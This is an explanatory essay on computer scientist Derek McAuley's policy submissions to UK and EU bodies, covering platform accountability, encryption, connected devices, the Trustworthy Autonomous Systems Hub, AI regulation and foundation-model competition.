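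McAuley, Koene and Chen (2019) applied similar reasoning to social media in *Response to Call for Evidence*, a September submission to a House of Lords committee on democracy. Platforms had designed their algorithms to gain users and hold their attention, and content that provokes outrage does this well. To appear politically neutral, the platforms promoted content based on likes and shares. The three argued that the platform should be accountable, because no one is accountable for what a crowd does and only the platform can see everything that happens on it.

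This is a good argument against blaming the crowd, but it doesn't settle the hard question of whether a platform should answer for illegal posts, for its ranking of legal ones or for the effect on public debate. They didn't answer the committee's question about improving moderation. On misinformation, they put more faith in teaching people to weigh arguments than in technology.

### Political adverts and real names

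Targeted advertising lets a party make different promises to different voters, and opponents may not see a false claim in time to correct it. McAuley and colleagues proposed a public archive of every online political advert and the criteria used to target it. Parties would also have to report what they spent on each platform and how they used it. A separate website would show voters which groups had targeted them.

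The case for an archive holds even if targeted adverts change few votes, because voters still have good reason to want to know what a party is telling other people. McAuley and Chen had treated the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political campaigns, as a sign of how much online adverts might affect democracy. The later submission mentioned only accusations that the company had unduly influenced the Brexit referendum. The Elections Act 2022 later required online political adverts to show who was behind them, but it didn't create an archive.

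McAuley, Koene and Chen were wary of making people use their real names online. They accepted that anonymity makes abuse easier to publish and harder to punish. But a real-name rule would mostly burden the people who follow it, because those who want to cause harm can give a false name, while members of vulnerable groups who comply may face retaliation for speaking out.

The Lords committee published its report, *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust*, on 29 June 2020, according to UK Parliament's *Democracy and Digital Technologies*. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Policy Impact* lists the report beneath the submission, but that doesn't show that the committee followed the submission's advice.

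### Encryption and scanning on the phone

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. McAuley, Koene and Chen defended strong encryption because it protects confidentiality and builds the trust that a democratic society needs. But they pointed out that the company running the service usually supplies the app that decrypts the messages. They thought it "entirely reasonable" for the app, once it had decrypted a message, to apply some of the controls required of platforms, in a way that limited the effect on privacy.

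Security researchers have since made a strong case against scanning on people's devices. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue that it undermines the purpose of encryption even if the encryption stays intact, because software examines everyone's private material, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Users can't easily check what the software is looking for, and a government could later demand that it look for more. Criminals can alter an image to avoid a match, and attackers who study the software can create harmless images that trigger one.

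How far this criticism applies depends on what the app does after finding something. If it blurs a violent image and lets the recipient decide whether to look, nothing leaves the phone and the conversation stays confidential, although the app may still make mistakes. If it reports the image to the company or the police, people can no longer rely on the conversation being private. McAuley and colleagues didn't say which they had in mind. Databox let its owner choose which apps examined the data, but a control imposed by law offers no such choice, and a later government could easily turn a local warning into a report. Misinformation would be a particularly poor target because there is no agreed list of false political claims to match messages against.

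### Connected devices and later law

Horizon submitted evidence to a Commons inquiry on digital data and the right to privacy in January 2022. In June, McAuley, Crabtree and colleagues (2022), in *Response to Call for Evidence*, advised another Commons committee on connected technology in homes, workplaces and cities. They preferred devices that could work without a company's cloud service. Such devices send less data out of the home and keep working when the broadband fails. McAuley and his colleagues said that a smoke alarm that needs the internet to raise the alarm would fail established British Standards. They gave Databox and Matter, an industry standard that lets devices from different makers communicate over the home network, as ways to rely less on the cloud.

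Cloud-free devices also last longer if the manufacturer closes its service, but their owners still depend on the manufacturer for updates to keep them secure.

McAuley and colleagues said the first step should be to enforce existing laws and standards, because many devices already broke them. They particularly wanted enforcement of data protection by design and default, which requires building in safeguards and making protective settings the default. This would do more than Databox to help children and others who can't be expected to understand a privacy policy.

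They welcomed the government's product security bill and wanted every connected device sold in Britain to have password protection, authentication and encryption. The resulting Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 met part of that request. Since April 2024, manufacturers have not been allowed to sell consumer devices with a universal default password. They must also tell people how to report a security flaw and how long updates will continue. The rules don't require encryption, a minimum number of years of updates or the ability to work without the cloud.

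The submission also opposed government plans to weaken data protection law. Under the accountability principle, an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the law. It must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts using personal data in a way that could seriously harm people. McAuley and colleagues warned that removing these duties would take away tools needed to keep connected devices safe and private. Without them, a regulator might learn of a problem only after a device was in people's homes.

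Parliament kept both duties in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An earlier bill would have cut back impact assessments, but it lapsed at the 2024 election. The 2025 Act did relax the limits on significant decisions that software makes alone, and the submission had counted those limits among the main legal safeguards. The Act also lets ministers extend the Open Banking model to other industries, which is closer to the data mobility that McAuley and the rest of the competition panel recommended in 2019.

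## What did McAuley do in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, and what did McAuley argue about AI?

In advice on connected devices, McAuley asked manufacturers to show that their products were safe before people relied on them. From 2020 McAuley worked on the same problem for autonomous systems, as deputy director of the TAS Hub and head of its Nottingham team. In the same years McAuley and various colleagues advised the European Commission and the CMA on AI. They wanted outside experts to check high-risk systems before they were sold, and regulators to act early against companies that could dominate the market.

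### The hub and its programme

UKRI announced the hub on 4 June 2020, according to the University of Southampton (2020). Southampton led it, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners, and Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, directed it. The hub was at the centre of a £33 million programme that also funded separate research teams, or "nodes". UKRI had planned seven nodes, but the programme had six, which covered trust, resilience, security, verification, regulation and the way systems adapt. Middleton (2021), who sat on the hub's defence and security committee, put the hub's share at £11.7 million and each node's at £3 million, over four years.

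The hub connected the nodes and paid for research to complement theirs. It set aside up to £5 million for projects worth £50,000 to £150,000 each, and let researchers across the UK apply. It also ran a doctoral training network and answered government consultations.

McAuley led the Nottingham team from the start, and it included researchers from computing, engineering, law, medicine, psychology and sociology. *Advisory Group and Hub Liaison*, a page from the security node (TAS-S), lists McAuley as one of three people who linked that node to the hub. It's unclear how the director and his deputies divided decisions, or which projects McAuley had a say in. By March 2024 a professor at King's College London also had the title of deputy director, so the hub may have had one deputy from each partner university.

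That month the programme showed its work at a two-day event in London. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 stands, including DAISY, a robot-assisted system for assessing patients in emergency departments, and Kaspar, a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect. Others covered forest pests, robotic wheelchairs and who is responsible when an autonomous system fails. Ramchurn called these "early results", but the brochure mostly describes what the projects were for. For example, it says that DAISY "aims to reduce patient overcrowding" but doesn't report whether it reduced crowding in any hospital. McAuley had retired from Horizon two months earlier and doesn't appear in the event programme.

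### Trusted and trustworthy

In the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, McAuley said research was needed to ensure autonomous systems were "built in ways that engender trust", because society would benefit from them only if people adopted them.

Wider adoption increases both the benefit of a good system and the harm from a bad one. A contact-tracing app, for example, can record an encounter only if both people have it. If people mix at random and half of them install the app, it covers 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of their encounters. If 80% install it, it covers 64%. If one alert in five is wrong, the rise from 50% to 80% produces about 2.6 times as many alerts, both correct and wrong.

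People can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it. McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) gave the example of TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, in *Response to the Public Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper*. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a regulator's charges that it had skipped many of the yearly checks behind the seal. Visitors couldn't tell which sites the company had checked.

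McAuley's argument also leaves out systems that people can't refuse. A bank can adopt automated credit scoring, one of McAuley's own examples, whether or not borrowers trust it.

To address undeserved trust, the hub aimed for systems that are "both trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", in the University of Southampton's words. A system is trustworthy if it meets standards that somebody can check, and trusted if people are willing to rely on it. Middleton's slides list verification, safety arguments and protection against attack as part of the design process, and public perceptions, regulation and certification under societal acceptance. In The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, a Southampton AI professor pointed out that people may distrust even a thoroughly tested system if it uses their personal data in ways they don't want.

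This distinction works only if somebody checks the system independently of how popular it is, and the hub wasn't always clear about that. In *Response to the Competition and Markets Authority Call for Information*, McAuley, Norman and colleagues (March 2021) wrote that autonomous systems must be "trustworthy by design", and that both formal certification and the opinions of users, industry and the public should help to judge whether they are. Users can notice things that a test misses, but if their approval counts as evidence that a system is trustworthy, a badly made system will be rated too highly when it is popular.

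### The NHS COVID-19 app

In July 2020, two months before the NHS contact-tracing app launched across England and Wales, McAuley, Koene and Chen sent evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. They focused on what the government should check before asking people to use measures like the app.

Officials had tried an early version of the app on the Isle of Wight and assessed its effect on privacy. McAuley, Koene and Chen thought this assessment was too narrow, because an app in widespread use could also affect the right to life, freedom of assembly and protection from discrimination. They wanted a full human rights assessment before each measure began and regular reviews of whether it worked and should continue. They also wanted the government to collect no more data than it needed, and praised its guidance on visitor records for telling businesses to take only specified details.

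They were concerned that the technology might leave some people out or treat them worse. People without a good phone or broadband would get less from digital services. "Immunity passports", which the government was still considering, might keep some groups out of shops or public services, and the effects of the virus already varied by sex, race and age.

These checks would matter even if everyone trusted the app. But a full assessment takes time, and delay in an epidemic can lead to deaths, which is itself a human rights problem. McAuley and colleagues didn't say what a government should do when it can't wait. A short assessment before launch and a fuller one soon afterwards would fit their request for regular reviews.

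In 2021 and 2022, McAuley co-wrote surveys of public trust in the app. Such surveys can show who trusts an app and why, but not whether it deserves that trust.

### What Horizon wrote about algorithms in 2017

Horizon had advised Parliament on algorithms before the hub existed, but not all of that advice was McAuley's. Horizon's list of submissions includes *Written evidence (AIC0208)*, on AI, which Koene (2017) alone wrote for a House of Lords committee in September 2017. Koene predicted that after about five years progress would depend less on extra data and processing power and more on scientific breakthroughs. That prediction has not held up well, because much of the later progress came from training larger models on more data.

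The Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute and a research group at Oxford wrote *Algorithms in decision-making*, which went to a Commons committee in April 2017. It names McAuley as the head of UnBias, the project behind it, but nobody signed it individually, so it is best treated as the view of the two groups.

They distinguished between bias that an algorithm needs for its task and bias that it doesn't. A hospital algorithm that puts frail patients first is biased on purpose. It could also favour patients from certain postcodes for no medical reason, and the hospital may not notice unless somebody looks. The groups wanted people to be able to understand decisions about them and challenge those they thought unfair. To protect trade secrets, they suggested that expert auditors could examine the code and data under a confidentiality agreement, although the person affected would then have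 to trust the auditor.

In *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also wanted people to be able to challenge significant decisions. It asked the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to evaluate audits and certification. The committee went further on openness, saying that algorithms affecting the public should be transparent by default.

### The European AI law

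McAuley, Koene and Chen signed the June 2020 response to the European Commission, whose White Paper set out options for an AI law. The Commission was considering compulsory rules for high-risk systems only. It would generally count a system as high-risk if both its sector, such as healthcare, and its particular use were risky. The three agreed with limiting compulsory rules to high-risk systems but rejected this way of identifying them, without explaining why.

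Their general comments suggest a reason. They thought the Commission focused too much on immediate risks and too little on slow, hard-to-see effects. They wanted it to keep measuring how AI affected different groups, even when the system counted as low-risk. For example, if a shop's software charged people in poor areas slightly more, each customer would lose little, but the total loss across millions of purchases could be large.

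McAuley and colleagues also wanted the EU's innovation hubs to train small businesses to choose an AI product and handle its limitations. Most small businesses can't judge the technical differences between AI products or negotiate with the supplier, and they often have to take a product "as is".

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. It gave McAuley and colleagues some of what they wanted:

| Request in June 2020 | EU law in late 2026 |
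| --- | --- |
| Say what counts as AI | The AI Act defines an AI system |
| Have outsiders assess high-risk systems before sale | Developers can assess themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment |
| Keep facial recognition out of public places until a specific law allows it | The Act bans live use by police except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people, and requires prior approval |
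| Create a voluntary label that helps buyers compare lower-risk products | The Act has no such label and encourages voluntary codes of conduct |
| Update liability law for AI | A 2024 directive extends product liability to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it |

The biggest difference is who does the checking. Self-assessment is cheaper and doesn't depend on finding enough qualified inspectors, but the developer has an interest in passing. Outside assessors can have a conflict of interest too, as TRUSTe did when it depended on fees from the websites it certified. McAuley and colleagues drew the same lesson and asked for strict accreditation of anyone who awarded an AI label.

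They had mixed feelings about labels in general, which could help people choose but could also make them trust a product too much. They therefore wanted labels to explain a system's limitations and let buyers compare it with others. Chen, writing alone in Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Europe at the Digital Crossroads*, added that labels could shift the work of enforcement onto consumers. A sensible choice for one buyer may also be bad for everyone else.

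The three thought accident victims would struggle to trace the cause through a long supply chain and software that nobody could easily explain. They suggested that people injured by self-driving vehicles or workplace robots might receive compensation without having to prove fault.

### Algorithms and consumers

In January 2021, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for views on how algorithms could harm consumers and competition. McAuley and nine colleagues from Horizon and the hub replied on 16 March, the deadline. They accepted the CMA's list of harms and added four more.

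One concern was the effect on young people's mental health of feeds that use detailed personal data to hold their attention. Another was the collection of too much data, which they considered harmful even without misuse, because companies would come to know far more about customers than customers knew about them. They also wanted regulators to look at discrimination against poorer people, since equality law mostly covers characteristics such as race, sex and disability. The last concern was a dominant company's power to share valuable data with favoured partners and withhold it from everyone else.

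They illustrated the point about poorer people with the 2020 school grades. When the pandemic cancelled exams, an official algorithm used each school's past results to help set its pupils' grades. McAuley and colleagues argued that people rejected the algorithm because it made explicit an advantage they already knew private schools gave their pupils. In their view, even an accurate algorithm can be unacceptable if it reproduces an unfair situation. They said designers should take active steps to make society fairer, which goes well beyond removing errors. But people disagree about what would be fairer, and McAuley and colleagues didn't say who should decide.

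Their main practical proposal was for the CMA to draw up a "safe list" of clearly lawful uses of algorithms and a "no go list" of clearly unfair ones. Companies would then know what was allowed, and the regulator could act without first defining manipulation precisely. The lists would be hard to apply to another problem the submission raised, which is that companies can exploit passing insecurities and weaknesses that depend on the situation. The same loan advert may be harmless to most people but harmful to somebody who has just lost a job. For such cases the CMA would have to fall back on the general duty to trade fairly.

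McAuley and colleagues also criticised the CMA for not opening a full market investigation into digital advertising, which they said could have led the industry to expect weak enforcement.

The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), a summary of the 35 responses, repeats this criticism almost word for word. It also includes the two lists, the point about poorer people and the warning about passing weaknesses. It doesn't attribute the points, but the wording is so close that the hub's response was almost certainly the source. The summary only reports opinions, so it doesn't show that the CMA agreed.

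The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 later replaced the list of sales practices that are always illegal with a new one that adds fake reviews. It also let the CMA fine companies for breaking consumer law without first taking them to court. That meets part of the request for stronger enforcement, but the new list covers sales practices in general and isn't a guide to algorithms.

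### Foundation models

In 2023 the CMA asked how the market for foundation models, large AI models that companies adapt to many tasks, might develop. The TAS Hub replied in June with *AI Foundation Models* (Krook, Anderson et al., 2023). McAuley was one of its six signatories, along with Ramchurn and researchers from Southampton, Edinburgh and Bristol.

Krook and colleagues doubted that strong competition would develop, because few companies could pay for the computing power and companies already dominant in other markets were using profits from those markets to build or fund models. Letting other businesses connect their software to a model wouldn't necessarily help. For example, if a start-up builds a legal advice service on a large company's model, the company can see how the start-up uses the model and launch its own version if the market looks profitable. Krook and colleagues wanted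 a code of conduct quickly, as the competition panel had recommended in 2019.

Their forecast looks too pessimistic about the number of competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google for the best model, and anyone can download capable open models, which they had mentioned as a possible way for smaller organisations to compete. But their point about funding was a good one, since Microsoft put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic.

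Krook and colleagues also warned about "common mode failure", in which many products fail together because they share a part. Suppose a hospital uses three systems to catch the same error, and each misses it 1% of the time. If the systems fail independently, all three will miss it in about one case in a million. If they all use one foundation model and the flaw is in that model, all three may miss it in one case in a hundred. This is a strong argument for testing the model as well as each product. Krook and colleagues recommended both, before and after release.

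Its other recommendations were less consistent. It said that a national regulator was unlikely to control the market for the models themselves and should concentrate on how companies adapt them. But it also recommended that Britain's Digital Markets Unit make developers, most of them foreign, open up their training data and design. On bias, it praised a commercial product, relying on the manufacturer's description of it.

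The CMA's first report on foundation models, in September 2023, proposed voluntary principles instead of a code. By early December 2026 the CMA had not designated any company for its foundation models. The closest match to the transparency request is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks.

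McAuley doesn't appear to have made any individual public statement about generative AI or severe risks from advanced AI. The closest is the 2023 response, in which all six signatories wrote that companies were using "the rhetoric of existential threat" to lobby for rules that only the largest of them could meet.

Krook and colleagues gave no evidence for this. A warning can be true even if a company benefits from frightening regulators, and some of the people giving this one had no such company to protect. On 30 May 2023, days before the hub replied, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk signed by academics such as Yoshua Bengio as well as the heads of AI companies. The six signatories of the hub's reply also didn't deny that the threat was real. Elsewhere they wrote that foundation models might present "unknown and unpredictable risks" and that a regulator who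 waited for a problem might act too late. Their sentence about the threat therefore doesn't show that McAuley dismissed severe risks or had a settled view of them.

### Work since 2024

McAuley now works freelance at Responsible AI UK, a £31 million programme, but hasn't said publicly what the work involves. Ramchurn became the programme's chief executive in 2023, according to Connected Places Catapult's *Meet the academic building trust in artificial intelligence*. In 2024 McAuley co-wrote a paper on tools for extracting data from mobile phones.

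Imagination Lancaster's *Professor Derek McAuley* links McAuley to InterNET ZERO, a project on making autonomous systems use resources more responsibly. Michael Stead of Lancaster University presented the project at the hub's showcase in March 2024, so it began before or very soon after McAuley's retirement. The AI submissions largely left out resource use, but a system can be safe, fair and popular and still use too much energy and material.
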